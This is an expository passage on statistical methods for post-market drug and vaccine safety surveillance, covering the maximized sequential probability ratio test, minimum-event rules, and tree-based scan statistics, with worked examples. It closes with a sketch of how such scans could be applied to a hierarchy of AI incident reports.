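*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* sets out how to calculate the critical value without simulation or normal approximations. Between events the statistic can only fall, because µ grows while c stays the same. An alarm can therefore happen only at the moment of an event, and only if that event arrives early enough. The calculation has three steps:

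1. Pick a trial critical value. For each n, find the largest expected count at which the nth event would still raise an alarm.
2. Work out the probability, with R = 1, that at least one event beats its deadline before T. On the clock of expected counts, events then arrive at an average rate of one per unit, so the probability has an exact formula that proceeds event by event.
3. If the probability is above alpha, try a higher critical value, and if it is below, try a lower one. Each attempt halves the remaining range.

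For T = 20 and an alpha of 5%, the critical value is 3.628. The first event raises an alarm if it occurs before µ reaches 0.0099, the second before 0.128, the third before 0.373 and the fourth before 0.709. In the running example, where µ grows by half an event a week, the first event raises an alarm only if it occurs within about three hours of the start of vaccination.

The critical value rises with T because a longer period gives more chances for a false alarm. It rises slowly, from 2.854 for T = 1 to 3.468 for T = 10, 3.952 for T = 100 and 4.325 for T = 1,000. Looks late in a long period share most of their data with the looks just before them, so each adds little risk of a false alarm.

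Suppose the vaccine analysts choose T = 20, or 40 weeks of monitoring, and reach week 8, when µ is 4. Ten events give a statistic of (4 − 10) + 10 ln 2.5 = 3.16, which is below the critical value of 3.628. Eleven events give 4.13, which triggers an alarm. A single test at the 5% level would need only nine. Chance alone produces eleven or more events by week 8 about 0.3% of the time. The test is this strict so that the chance of a false alarm across all looks stays within 5%.

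The table compares the number of events needed at several points with the numbers that a single test and Wald's test require, using r = 2 and the boundaries given earlier.

| Expected events (week) | One test at 5% | Wald's test, r = 2 | Maximized test, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (1) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 (4) | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 (8) | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 (20) | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| 20 (40) | 29 | 34 | 34 |

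At these points, the maximized test needs at most one more event than the test with a fixed r. In the first month it needs one fewer, because a cluster that early fits a relative risk far above 2, and the maximized test uses the best-fitting value in its likelihood ratio.

### Power and time to an alarm

The same calculation with R above 1 gives the power and the average time to an alarm. Each cell in the table, which comes from Kulldorff and Silva, shows the power followed by the mean expected count at the alarm. In the running example, doubling that count converts it to weeks.

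| T | Critical value | R = 1.5 | R = 2 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.297 | 19%, 1.8 | 45%, 2.1 | 88%, 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.468 | 28%, 4.0 | 69%, 4.1 | 99%, 2.5 |
| 20 | 3.628 | 45%, 8.7 | 92%, 7.0 | 100%, 2.7 |
| 50 | 3.820 | 80%, 20.5 | 100%, 8.9 | 100%, 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.952 | 98%, 29.9 | 100%, 9.3 | 100%, 2.9 |
| 200 | 4.075 | 100%, 33.0 | 100%, 9.6 | 100%, 3.0 |

The average times to an alarm include only the runs that end in one. With T = 5 and R = 1.5, the mean is only 1.8 expected events, but four runs in five never raise an alarm, and the few that do have had a cluster of early cases by chance. The mean describes how long a harmful product is likely to go undetected only when the power is close to 100%.

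Read that way, the table shows that the surveillance limit matters mostly for small increases in risk. A limit of 20 expected events is more than enough to detect a tripled risk, but detecting a 50% increase requires a limit of about 100.

### A rule of thumb for the delay

A short calculation gives nearly the same delays as the exact one. If the true relative risk is R from the start, the observed count stays close to Rµ. Putting c = Rµ into the statistic gives

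LLR ≈ µ(R ln R − R + 1)

so the statistic climbs at a steady average rate for each expected event. It reaches the critical value, CV, when

µ ≈ CV / (R ln R − R + 1)

For a doubled risk, the denominator is 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.386. With T = 200, the critical value is 4.075, so the predicted delay is 10.5 expected events (21 weeks), compared with an exact delay of 9.6 expected events.

| R | Rise per expected event | Predicted delay, T = 200 | Exact mean delay | Extra cases by the alarm |
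|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.108 | 37.7 | 33.0 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 0.386 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1.296 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 2.545 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

The prediction is 14% too long for R = 1.5 and about 1% too long for R = 4. It is too long because the test fits R to the data, including their random variation, which adds about half a unit to the statistic on average. For large risks, an opposite error nearly cancels this one, because the statistic jumps with each event and is usually somewhat above the critical value when it crosses.

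The rule fails when the predicted delay is close to T or above it. With T = 20 and R = 1.5, it predicts a delay of 33.5 expected events, so most runs end without an alarm, and the exact mean of 8.7 covers only the minority of runs that raise one. This makes the rule useful for choosing T, which is too low unless it is well above the predicted delay for the smallest risk that matters.

When R is close to 1, the denominator is approximately (R − 1)²/2, so halving the excess risk, R − 1, roughly quadruples the delay. A 30% increase in risk, which Wald's test with r = 2 would usually declare safe, takes about 100 expected events to detect, or nearly four years in the running example. The maximized test will probably detect it if T is large enough, but many people will have received the vaccine by then.

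The last column of the table gives the mean number of extra cases in the monitored group, which is the exact delay multiplied by R − 1. Small risks cause more harm than large ones before detection because the longer delay outweighs the lower rate. The delay grows only in proportion to the critical value, so a higher T lengthens it only slightly.

All of this assumes that the excess begins with the first dose, since harm that begins late takes longer to detect.

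### Matched and self-controlled data

The Poisson version requires an expected count, usually from past medical records. Analysts can avoid needing one by comparing vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people over the same period, or by comparing each person's risk window after vaccination with another window for the same person. Both designs use the binomial version of the test, which is based on how the cases divide between exposed and unexposed time.

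With equal amounts of each, a harmless vaccine gives every case a probability of one half of falling on the exposed side. If c of n cases do so, and c is more than half, the statistic is

LLR = c ln(c/n) + (n − c) ln((n − c)/n) + n ln 2

The last term of the sum changes if the groups or windows differ in size. Later versions allow the number of controls to vary from person to person. The surveillance limit is now the total number of cases in both groups.

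In *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007) track the statistic for facial paralysis after a meningococcal vaccine, which had to reach a critical value of 2.89 to raise an alarm. By week 12 there were two cases in the vaccinated group and none among the controls, which gave a value of 1.39. A third vaccinated case in week 14 raised it to 2.08, and a first control case in week 16 lowered it to 0.52. By week 44 each group had four cases and the statistic was zero. Four vaccinated cases with no control case would have given 2.77, just short of an alarm, and five would have given 3.47. The binomial version therefore needs a minimum number of events to raise an alarm, since even four cases out of four would occur in the vaccinated group by chance 6.25% of the time if the vaccine had no effect.

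The drawback is slower detection, because the comparator's cases are few and random, which adds uncertainty that a well-established expected count would not have. If the risk doubles, the same rule-of-thumb calculation for one-to-one matching shows the statistic rising by only 0.17 per expected case in the exposed group, compared with 0.386 for the Poisson version. With similar critical values, detection therefore takes more than twice as long.

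A UK pilot that Maro and colleagues include tested both the Poisson and binomial versions on a known risk, seizures after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. It used monthly data on 28,249 first doses. The risk window was days 6–21 after vaccination, and the self-controlled comparison used days 1–5 and 22–32. For a relative risk of 2.5, the calculated power was 95% for the Poisson version and 85% for the binomial one, with alarms expected after about four and six months, respectively. Only the Poisson version raised an alarm. That fits its greater power, but the two versions also used different comparators, and a biased expected count can produce an alarm by itself.

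### An uncertain baseline

The Poisson version treats the expected count as exact. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* states that this assumes the reference rate contains no error. That is reasonable if the rate comes from thousands of past cases, but for rare illnesses there may be only a few dozen. A rate estimated from 20 cases has a standard error of about 22%, so a harmless vaccine can easily appear to raise the risk by a fifth, and more surveillance data will not correct the mistake.

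The conditional version of the test, CMaxSPRT, treats the historical count as random too. It compares the probability of both counts if the two periods have different rates with their probability if the rates are the same. Under this test, strong evidence requires both a large enough historical sample and an excess of new cases.

In the earlier example, eleven events against four expected gave a statistic of 4.13. The conditional statistic is 4.01 if the expected figure comes from 200 historical cases and 3.19 if it comes from 20. The conditional test has its own critical values. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) derives them exactly, along with the test's power and expected time to an alarm. The conditional test corrects only for random error in the baseline. A change in how doctors diagnose or record an illness would still distort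 the comparison, however many historical cases there were.

### First applications

Routine use of the test began in 2005 with the meningococcal vaccine, a new product for adolescents. By that summer, voluntary reports had linked the vaccine to a handful of Guillain-Barré cases. Lieu and colleagues combined weekly files from eight health plans and counted cases within 42 days of a dose. They monitored Guillain-Barré syndrome and facial paralysis as plausible harms, and seizures and low platelet counts mainly to try out the system. They set the surveillance limits by roughly estimating how many events would occur in two years.

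They ran the Poisson version on three of the four outcomes and the matched version on all four. Strict matching would have left about half of the vaccinated periods without a control, so they allowed differences of up to two years in age and eight weeks in calendar time, and relaxed other criteria where necessary. This raised the share of vaccinated periods with a control to about 99%.

After 106 weeks and 119,972 doses, the test had raised no alarm for any outcome. Seven cases of facial paralysis had occurred against 7.5 expected, and no cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome against 0.18 expected. Davis recalls that the absence of an alarm helped vaccination to continue nationally, but adds that a much larger study was still necessary. The need for a larger study deserves more weight, because with only 0.18 cases expected, the test had about an 8% chance of raising an alarm by then if the vaccine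 doubled the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and about 57% if it multiplied the risk by ten. The result for facial paralysis was more informative, because the test had a 45% to 69% chance of raising an alarm if the vaccine doubled the risk.

Lieu and colleagues also ran the test retrospectively on the RotaShield records. It raised an alarm after 16 weeks, in May 1999, about when an increase in voluntary reports was first attracting attention. This showed that the method could detect a real harm, but not that it would have detected this one much sooner than voluntary reporting did.

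Detecting harms from drugs took longer. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) applied the test to past claims from nine health plans, using five drug-event pairs with a known association and two without. The drugs included rofecoxib and cerivastatin, a cholesterol medicine. The test raised alarms for four of the five pairs with a known association, between 13 and 39 months after the start of surveillance, and for neither of the other two. Two pairs are too few to confirm that the false-alarm probability was 5%, because even a test with a 30% probability would have about an even chance of raising no false alarms in two attempts.

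In routine monitoring, the network later found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox carried about twice the seizure risk of giving the chickenpox vaccine separately (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). After confirmatory analyses, US authorities changed their policy to recommend separate injections for the first dose in most young children.

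The maximized test came into wide use. Leite (2018) found 31 near real-time vaccine surveillance systems, most of them American, of which 44% used the Poisson version of the test and 24% the binomial version. Of the 18 studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, 61% used some form of the test.

### Requiring a minimum number of events

The original test can raise an alarm after only two cases, and few regulators would act on so little evidence. By week 12 of the meningococcal study, there had been one case of low platelets, against 0.083 expected, which produced a test statistic of 1.58. A second case that week would have raised the statistic to 4.45, well above the critical value of 2.86.

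Some analysts dealt with this by ignoring alarms until two or three events had occurred, without changing the critical value. This lowered the false-alarm probability below 5% and wasted power. Kulldorff and Silva recalculated the critical values for tests that cannot raise an alarm before the Mth event. The table gives their results for T = 20, again with the power followed by the mean expected count at the alarm.

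| M | Critical value | R = 1.5 | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.628 | 45.0%, 8.68 | 92.1%, 6.96 | 100%, 2.67 | 100%, 1.41 |
| 3 | 3.288 | 49.2%, 8.65 | 93.6%, 6.62 | 100%, 2.53 | 100%, 1.37 |
| 6 | 2.998 | 53.1%, 8.92 | 94.8%, 6.57 | 100%, 2.69 | 100%, 1.65 |
| 10 | 2.717 | 56.2%, 9.47 | 95.7%, 6.96 | 100%, 3.50 | 100%, 2.51 |

Requiring three events before an alarm gives at least as much power and an earlier average alarm for every risk in the table. With T = 20, alarms on the first or second event account for about 1.6 of the original test's 5 percentage points of false-alarm probability. These alarms seldom catch a real harm much sooner, since a vaccine that triples the risk will soon produce a third and fourth case. Giving them up allows a lower critical value for the rest of surveillance.

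The best M depends on the true risk. When Kulldorff and Silva adjusted T to hold the power for R = 1.5 at 95%, detection was fastest with M = 10 for R = 1.5, M = 6 for R = 2, M = 3 for R = 3 and M = 2 for R = 4. Large risks do the most damage per week, which is a reason to avoid a high minimum. Kulldorff and Silva consider anything from 3 to 6 reasonable and suggest 4 if a single number is needed. They acknowledge that the gains are modest, but setting a minimum only slightly lengthens surveillance when the product is safe.

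### Continuous or group sequential looks

Nelson, Wellman and colleagues (2016), in *A Synthesis of Current Surveillance Planning Methods for the Sequential Monitoring*, raise two objections to the network's original approach of testing every week against a constant critical value. The constant value makes it too easy to raise an alarm early, and several studies in the network had produced false alarms on little data. Continuous testing also has less power than a few planned looks if the total sample is fixed.

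They favour group sequential designs with some caution at the start. Their leading example is a study of Pentacel, a combination vaccine for infants. The investigators planned 12 looks and did the first after a year of use, at 33,308 doses. They planned later looks every 3,500 doses for common outcomes, up to about 72,000 doses, and every 10,500 for rare ones, up to about 150,000. The investigators chose these maximums to give at least 80% power for specified relative risks. Earlier studies in the network had typically run for two or three years regardless of power.

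A year earlier, Silva and Kulldorff had argued for continuous looks in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis for post-market drug and vaccine safety surveillance*, which proves that for any group sequential design there is a continuous design that is uniformly better. For Poisson counts, this is because a cumulative count can't fall. If the analysts would raise an alarm on finding at least 16 events at a planned look, they can instead raise it when the sixteenth event occurs, and the same runs will end in an alarm, only sooner.

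In the running example, the single look at week 20 has a threshold of 16 events. If the analysts keep that threshold but watch continuously, the false-alarm probability stays at 4.9% and the power for a doubled risk at 84%, while the average alarm moves from week 20 to about week 15. The maximized test with the same 20-week limit has 69% power, and its average alarm comes at about week 8.

The two sides were therefore measuring different things. Testing continuously does not necessarily reduce power. Power falls when a design spends alpha on early looks, as a design with a constant critical value does, but spending alpha early also allows faster detection. If the vaccine quadruples the risk, the maximized test raises an alarm after about 3 weeks on average, while the sixteenth event takes about 8 weeks to occur.

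Nelson and colleagues are right that early alarms based on a few cases cause trouble. Requiring a minimum number of events before an alarm solves this problem and detects large risks sooner than a delayed start does. With T = 20, power for a doubled risk is 95.2% if testing starts after three expected events and 94.8% if an alarm requires six observed events. For a quadrupled risk, the average alarm comes at 3.17 expected events with the delayed start and at 1.65 with the minimum. Kulldorff and Silva see no reason to delay testing deliberately, though they provide critical values for systems that cannot start on time.

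The frequency of new data often determines whether analysts use a continuous or a group design. The Vaccine Safety Datalink received new records weekly, while Mini-Sentinel, the FDA's pilot network for monitoring drugs and other products, updated its records about quarterly, so its analysts mostly used group designs. Even these rarely ran as planned. For the blood thinner rivaroxaban, the Mini-Sentinel team planned five looks at up to about 16,000 new users, but about 15,000 people had already started the drug by the first look.

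Batches create a further problem for critical values that assume continuous testing. In the running example, the first weekly file arrives when µ is 0.5, after the deadlines for the first three events have passed. Alarms on those events are therefore impossible, and most of the alpha set aside for them goes unused. Maro and colleagues call this "alpha wasting". The remedy is to calculate the critical value for each batch as it arrives, from the alpha still available. The latest version of the software package Sequential (Silva and Kulldorff, 2026) does this without requiring the batch sizes in advance.

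## Scanning a tree of outcomes, 2003–2026

Each test described so far covers a single outcome, which investigators must choose in advance. Lieu and colleagues monitored four outcomes after meningococcal vaccination. If the vaccine had damaged the kidneys, their tests could not have detected it, because kidney disease was not one of the four.

Analysts could test each of the thousands of other diagnoses in health databases, but 6,000 separate tests at the 5% level could produce up to 300 false alarms for a harmless product at a single look. Analysts also don't know how broadly to define each outcome. *Drug safety data mining with a tree-based scan statistic* (2013) gives the example of a drug that might damage only the mitral valve, all the heart valves, or the heart in several ways. Doctors may also record the same seizure in a feverish child as "convulsions", "febrile convulsions" or "complex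 febrile convulsions", according to *TreeScan Basics*, a guide from the Sentinel Initiative, the FDA's national monitoring system. Testing each code separately splits the cases into groups too small to notice, while a single test for all diseases of the nervous system hides them among unrelated cases.

Martin Kulldorff, who developed the maximized test, proposed a solution with two colleagues in *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003). Their method tests every level of a hierarchy at once and adjusts once for all the overlapping tests. Their example had one outcome, death from silicosis (a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust), and a tree of occupations that might raise the risk. Drug researchers later reversed this arrangement, using one product and a tree of diagnoses.

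### The scan, step by step

Analysts choose the tree before they see the data. Maro, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Power for Postlicensure Medical Product Safety Data Mining*, started from about 13,000 diagnosis codes in a standard classification. They removed conditions that a vaccine is unlikely to cause, those that take longer than a few weeks to appear, such as cancer, and common complaints such as fever. The remaining 6,162 codes are the leaves of the tree. Branches group related leaves, and larger branches group those, up to 18 body systems. Febrile convulsions, for example, belong to convulsions, which belong to "epilepsy; convulsions", which belong to diseases of the nervous system. The tree had 6,861 nodes in total.

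A cut is any single leaf, or any branch together with everything below it. The scan then works as follows:

1. For each cut, add up the observed events and the expected events.
2. Give each cut a score, which is the Poisson log-likelihood ratio from the maximized test.
3. Find the highest score on the tree. This is the test statistic.
4. Simulate many datasets, often 9,999 or 99,999, in which the product has no effect, and find the highest score in each.
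5. Rank the real maximum among the simulated ones. With 999 simulated datasets, a real maximum that ranks fifth from the top has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

The fourth and fifth steps adjust for multiple testing. Each simulated maximum is the highest score that chance produced anywhere on the tree, and a cut raises an alarm at the 5% level if it scores higher than 95% of these maxima. More than one cut can pass. If the product is harmless, the chance that at least one cut passes is 5%, no matter how many cuts the tree has.

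A branch and its leaves share cases, so dividing alpha by the number of cuts would set the threshold too high, as it does with repeated looks. The simulated datasets contain the same overlaps as the real dataset.

The simulations assume that events are independent, but one illness can produce several visits with slightly different codes. Maro and colleagues therefore counted a diagnosis only if the patient had no other diagnosis from the same third-level group in the previous 183 days.

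### A small tree

Suppose that three related leaves form one branch. Each expects 4 events.

| Cut | Expected | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf A | 4 | 7 | 0.92 |
| Leaf B | 4 | 8 | 1.55 |
| Leaf C | 4 | 7 | 0.92 |
| Branch (A, B and C) | 12 | 22 | 3.33 |

None of the leaves is convincing alone. If the analysts tested only the three leaves, chance would produce a best score of 1.55 or more about 15% of the time. The branch provides stronger evidence because its score of 3.33 is nearly the sum of its leaves' scores, 3.38. With all four cuts in the scan, chance produces a maximum of 3.33 or more only about 1.3% of the time.

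That p-value applies only to this tiny tree. If a tree had 100 such families (400 cuts), chance would produce a score of 3.33 or more somewhere on it 72% of the time. With alpha at 5%, the next table shows how many events the branch needs for an alarm as the search widens, and how likely it is to have that many if the product doubles the risk.

| What the analysts test | Cuts | Events needed on the branch | Chance of reaching that number |
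|---|---|---|---|
| This branch alone | 1 | 19 | 87% |
| The small tree | 4 | 21 | 76% |
| 100 such families | 400 | 27 | 30% |

A search a hundred times as wide requires only six more events for an alarm, but with so little data, that cuts the chance of an alarm by more than half. More data can make up for the loss. If every expected count doubles, the branch in the 400-cut tree needs 44 events and has a 74% chance of reaching that number.

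Maro and colleagues estimated the power of a realistic scan by adding artificial harms to simulated data. With 500,000 vaccinated people, the scan had at least 98% power to detect one extra case per 10,000 people, whichever outcome they chose. The same number of extra cases was easier to detect for a rare outcome. They expected 0.3 cases of optic neuritis (inflammation of the optic nerve) per million doses, so five extra cases would be conspicuous, but they expected 96 cases of fainting, so five more could easily be chance.

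They also tried removing the broadest branches, because a regulator learns very little from an alarm for "diseases of the circulatory system". Removing them didn't change the power, since the top of the tree contains few of the cuts and the leaves account for nearly all the power lost in a wide search.

### Poisson, Bernoulli and tree-temporal versions

The method has three main versions, which differ in where the expected counts come from.

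| Version | Comparison | Suitable designs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Observed events against a background rate | A cohort of users, with rates from unexposed people or past records |
| Bernoulli | How the cases divide between two groups or periods | Users matched with users of another drug, or fixed risk and control windows for each person |
| Tree-temporal | When the cases occur after exposure | Self-controlled studies in which the risk window is unknown |

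The small tree uses the Poisson version. The Bernoulli version gives each cut the score from the binomial form of the maximized test.

Both versions apply the same risk window to thousands of outcomes, although an allergic reaction may appear within minutes and an autoimmune disease after weeks. Maro and colleagues found that a window twice as long as the true one reduced power from 98% to 29% for detecting 100 extra cases of fainting per million doses. A window that is too short does not bias the relative risk, but it discards cases, as if fewer people had received the vaccine.

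The tree-temporal version searches over time windows as well as cuts. Its null hypothesis, as stated in *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety*, is that no leaf or branch has an unusual cluster of events in time. Suppose 20 cases of an illness occur in the 56 days after vaccination, ten of them in the first week and four in the next three weeks. Comparing the first 28 days with the last 28 gives a split of 14 to 6 and a score of 1.65, while comparing the first week with the other seven gives a score of 8.27. The scan tries many windows and keeps the highest score. It searches the simulated datasets in the same way, so the p-value accounts for the extra choices. Researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink used this version to look for more than 60,000 possible adverse events in the 56 days after the bivalent COVID-19 vaccines.

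A comparison within each person can't detect a risk that stays high throughout follow-up, because the risk is then just as high during the control period. Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, tested this self-controlled scan alongside two versions that compare vaccinated people with a control group. One of these used the log-rank test, which compares the timing of events between groups and allows for people who leave a study early. In simulations, the self-controlled scan was sensitive to short-lived effects, and the log-rank version was best at detecting persistent ones.

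They also applied all three to two large trials of a shingles vaccine and checked the alarms against its known side effects. After the first dose, the self-controlled scan detected 80 true effects, and 60% of its alarms were correct. The log-rank version detected 49, with 69% of its alarms correct, and the simpler group comparison detected 38, with 90% correct. An effect counted as true only if it was already in the vaccine's reference safety information, so the alarms counted as incorrect were not necessarily chance results.

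### When every diagnosis becomes more common

People often see a doctor more than usual around the time of a vaccination, and the follow-up visits and tests produce diagnoses of every kind. In the records Maro and colleagues used, recently vaccinated people had 379 events, when 164 were expected.

A much smaller rise can make false alarms likely in the basic Poisson scan. A broad branch with 4,000 expected events scores 4.9 if its count is 5% too high and 19.4 if it is 10% too high. Maro and colleagues simulated 500,000 people and a harmless vaccine. When all diagnoses rose by 5%, the false-alarm probability increased from 5% to 24%. It was 82% with an 8% rise and 98% with a 10% rise.

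The conditional version of the scan avoids this by comparing each cut's share of all events with its expected share. Suppose the small branch belongs to a tree with 120 expected events and 180 observed ones. The branch's expected share is a tenth of the 180, or 18 events, so its 22 events score only 0.46 instead of 3.33. In the simulations, the conditional version held the false-alarm probability at 5% even when all diagnoses became six times as common.

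However, the correction reduces power. Maro and colleagues estimated 97% power to detect 100 extra cases of fainting per million doses when other diagnoses were at their usual level, but 59% when they were 50% more common. A large real harm also adds to the total, so the conditional version counts part of it as background. In a simulation with 1,000 vaccinated people and five extra cases, the conditional version had 79% power and the basic version had 89%. These losses seem worth accepting in most vaccine studies, because a small general rise is enough to make the basic version unreliable. The basic version is the better choice for a small group of early users if there is good reason to expect no such rise.

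### Several looks at a growing tree

Repeating a scan as data accumulate adds a second source of multiple testing. The Sentinel Initiative's *Sequential TreeScan Methods Development* describes a project that extended the Bernoulli version to data arriving in batches, both for matched users and for fixed time windows within each person.

Alpha spending is one way to make the adjustment. Suppose analysts plan five looks and assign 1 percentage point of alpha to each. At the first look, they simulate thousands of datasets in which the product causes no harm and set the critical value so that the maximum score exceeds it in 1% of them. For the second look, they add new simulated cases to the datasets that have not raised an alarm and choose a critical value that the maximum score exceeds in a further 1% of the original number of datasets. After five looks, 5% of the simulated datasets have raised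 an alarm on some cut at some look. Because each dataset keeps its data from earlier looks, the calculation accounts for the overlap between looks as well as between cuts.

*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found 44 studies of the tree scan and classed one of the vaccine studies as sequential. That study covered 999,876 doses of the recombinant herpes zoster (shingles) vaccine given to commercially insured Americans aged 50 and over between January 2018 and May 2020. The investigators compared days 1–28 after each dose with days 29–56 and looked at the data five times.

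The only alarms were for unspecified adverse effects or complications of immunization. Some alarms corresponded to as few as 2 extra cases per 100,000 doses. About 90% of the cases behind the alarms occurred in the week after vaccination, and the investigators thought they were probably fever, fatigue, headache and similar complaints.

This is good evidence against a common, serious and unexpected harm within four weeks, but much weaker evidence about rare ones. The illness in the running example affects one person in 100,000 in any six-week period, so among a million doses, about 7 cases would occur in the control window. If the vaccine tripled the risk, about 20 would occur in the risk window and the score would be about 3.3, well below the 6.9 required for an alarm on the branch in the 400-cut example. A test for this illness alone would be much more likely to detect the increase, so a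 tree scan supplements the tests for suspected harms rather than replacing them.

### A family tree of pathogens

The tree's leaves can represent things other than diagnoses. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* (Greene, Latash and colleagues, 2025) describes weekly scans at the New York City Health Department that looked for growing branches in the family trees of the COVID-19 virus and *Salmonella*.

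The names of virus variants record their descent. EG.5.1, for example, descends from EG.5, which descends from XBB.1.9.2. For *Salmonella*, the tree branched first by serotype and then by a genetic code of up to six numbers. Samples that shared more of these numbers were more closely related. Under the null hypothesis, each branch's share of all cases stayed constant. If a variant made up 5.4% of earlier cases and the recent period had 100 cases, its expected count was 5.4.

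| | COVID-19 virus | *Salmonella* |
|---|---|---|
| Data in each scan | Last 12 weeks | Last year |
| Recent periods tested | Last 14 to 28 days | Last 1 to 90 days |
| Threshold for an alarm | Recurrence interval of 365 days | Recurrence interval of 100 days |
| Equivalent p-value at one weekly scan | 1.9% | 7.0% |

These scans had no planned end, so the department used the recurrence interval, a counterpart of the average run length. The recurrence interval is how long weekly surveillance would have to run for chance alone to produce, on average, one cluster at least as unusual as the one observed.

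The scan on 22 June 2023 covered 200 nodes and took just over four minutes. It listed six growing variants, including EG.5.1, which had 11 cases against 2.5 expected and a recurrence interval of 35 years. The World Health Organization began monitoring the parent variant, EG.5, four weeks after the scan and named it a variant of interest three weeks after that. The lead is impressive for so few cases, but the listing is not equivalent to the WHO's decisions. The scan showed only that EG.5.1's share was growing in one city, and it listed five other variants too.

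The BQ variants show how much the method depends on the tree. Several had circulated in the city for over a month before the method flagged them in October 2022, because the naming software had been assigning their cases to an older branch. When an update gave them their own names, two of them immediately reached a recurrence interval of 19,231 years, the highest value that the number of simulations allowed.

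The *Salmonella* scans detected 17 clusters in a year, and nine of these had only two cases. Two clusters were data errors, because the database contained more than one sample from the same patient. Greene and colleagues considered the other 15 worth investigating:

- Two were typhoid or paratyphoid infections in families who had travelled.
- Two more involved families with shared exposures.
- Two belonged to larger outbreaks that crossed state or local boundaries.
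- Two came from strains that had been causing illness for a long time.
- Seven remained unsolved.

A threshold of 100 days allows three to four chance clusters a year, so some of the unsolved clusters may not have been outbreaks. But the scans also found two clusters that the city's laboratory could not have detected, because other laboratories had tested all the samples.

The city had genetic sequences for 62% of *Salmonella* cases but only 7% of COVID-19 cases, and *Salmonella* samples took a median of 22 days to receive their codes. Greene and colleagues recommend using the scan in addition to other methods of finding outbreaks.

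### How researchers use the method

Li and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2025 and found 44 studies, of which 31 applied the method and 13 developed it. Vaccines were the most common subject, with 16 studies, followed by drugs with 10. Eleven of the vaccine studies used the tree-temporal version, all with self-controlled designs. All the drug studies compared the drug with other drugs and used the Bernoulli version, and two also used the Poisson version. Although the method originated in surveillance, researchers have mostly used it to explore large databases after the fact.

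Thirty-three of the studies had statistically significant findings. That figure is a poor measure of how often the method is right, because studies without such findings may have gone unpublished and Li and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies they included.

The 2013 study that first applied the scan to drug safety followed up its alarms. It covered two antifungal drugs and two diabetes drugs, with 183 groups of diagnoses for each. The scan raised alarms for 24 of the 732 combinations, and removing overlaps left ten separate disease categories. Five were known side effects, four probably reflected the illness that the drug was treating, and one seemed worth further investigation. Brown, Petronis and colleagues (2013), in *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, analyzed the same data with another method and give an example of an illness having this effect. Patients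 who take pioglitazone have more eye disorders than other people because diabetes itself damages the eyes.

Chance could not explain most of these alarms, but only one in ten pointed to a possible new harm. The adjustment for multiple testing accounts only for random error. If the comparison is biased, a larger study is more likely to raise an alarm because of that bias.

The Sentinel Initiative treats an alarm as the start of an investigation. Its analysts first check whether the product's label already mentions the effect. If it does not, they consider which biases could have caused the alarm, how strong those biases would have to be, and whether the excess comes from one data provider. They then plan a separate analysis with a risk window and adjustments chosen for that outcome, because a scan of thousands of outcomes cannot tailor these to each one.

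### Harms that a scan can miss

Strict control of false alarms leaves many real effects undetected. Park, Jung and colleagues (2020) simulated reports on 500 drugs and 300 adverse events in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* and compared the tree scan with seven other methods. When there were no real effects, the scan raised a false alarm in about 5% of datasets, as intended. The reporting odds ratio, a common measure in databases of voluntary reports, raised one in over 90% of datasets at its usual threshold.

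When 3% of the adverse events were reported at 1.2 to 4 times the normal rate, the scan detected only 11% of them in the smallest datasets, but 96% of its detections were real. The reporting odds ratio detected 32%, and only 32% of its detections were real. With rates of up to 10 times normal, the scan detected 44%. Park and colleagues recommend using several methods together, which would detect some of the effects the scan missed but produce more false alarms.

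A scan also can't combine outcomes that are in different branches of the tree. Suppose the three leaves from the small tree belonged to different branches, each with 20 other events observed and 20 expected. Leaf B would still score 1.55, but its branch would have 28 events against 24 expected and score only 0.32. The three leaves would provide the same evidence as before, but no cut would combine them. A drug that damages small blood vessels could produce this pattern, with cases in the kidney, eye and skin branches. Greene and colleagues describe a similar weakness for outbreaks from reptiles or backyard poultry, which often involve several unrelated types of *Salmonella*.

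Analysts who suspect such a pattern can rearrange the tree, but they have to do so before seeing the data. If they regroup the outcomes after noticing three small excesses, the simulations no longer account for that choice. Outcomes they leave off the tree, as Maro and colleagues did with fever and cancer, can never trigger an alarm.

### What a tree of AI incidents would need

As with a new vaccine, nobody can list all the possible harms of a general-purpose AI model in advance. The obvious tree would group incidents by type of use, such as medical advice or programming, and by type of harm, such as a dangerous instruction or a leak of private data.

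These are two separate hierarchies, and a harm could be concentrated in a branch of either. A faulty update might make a model worse at medical questions in several ways, or make it leak private data in every kind of use. A tree that divides incidents first by use would scatter the leaks across its branches. Suppose there are 12 types of use, with one leak expected and two observed in each. Each leaf scores only 0.39, while a single branch for all leaks, with 24 observed against 12 expected, scores 4.64. The tree therefore needs both kinds of branch, with each leaf having one parent for its use and another for its harm. The scanning software already allows two parents, a feature the New York team adopted in 2024 for virus variants that descend from two others.

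The New York scans also suggest some practical requirements:

- Each incident should count once, even if one person reports it several times.
- The categories should stay stable. If a developer changes the system that classifies incidents, a branch can appear to grow overnight, as the BQ variants did.
- There must be a source of expected counts. Comparing each branch's share of incidents with its earlier share works without knowing the total amount of use, but cannot detect a rise that affects every branch equally.

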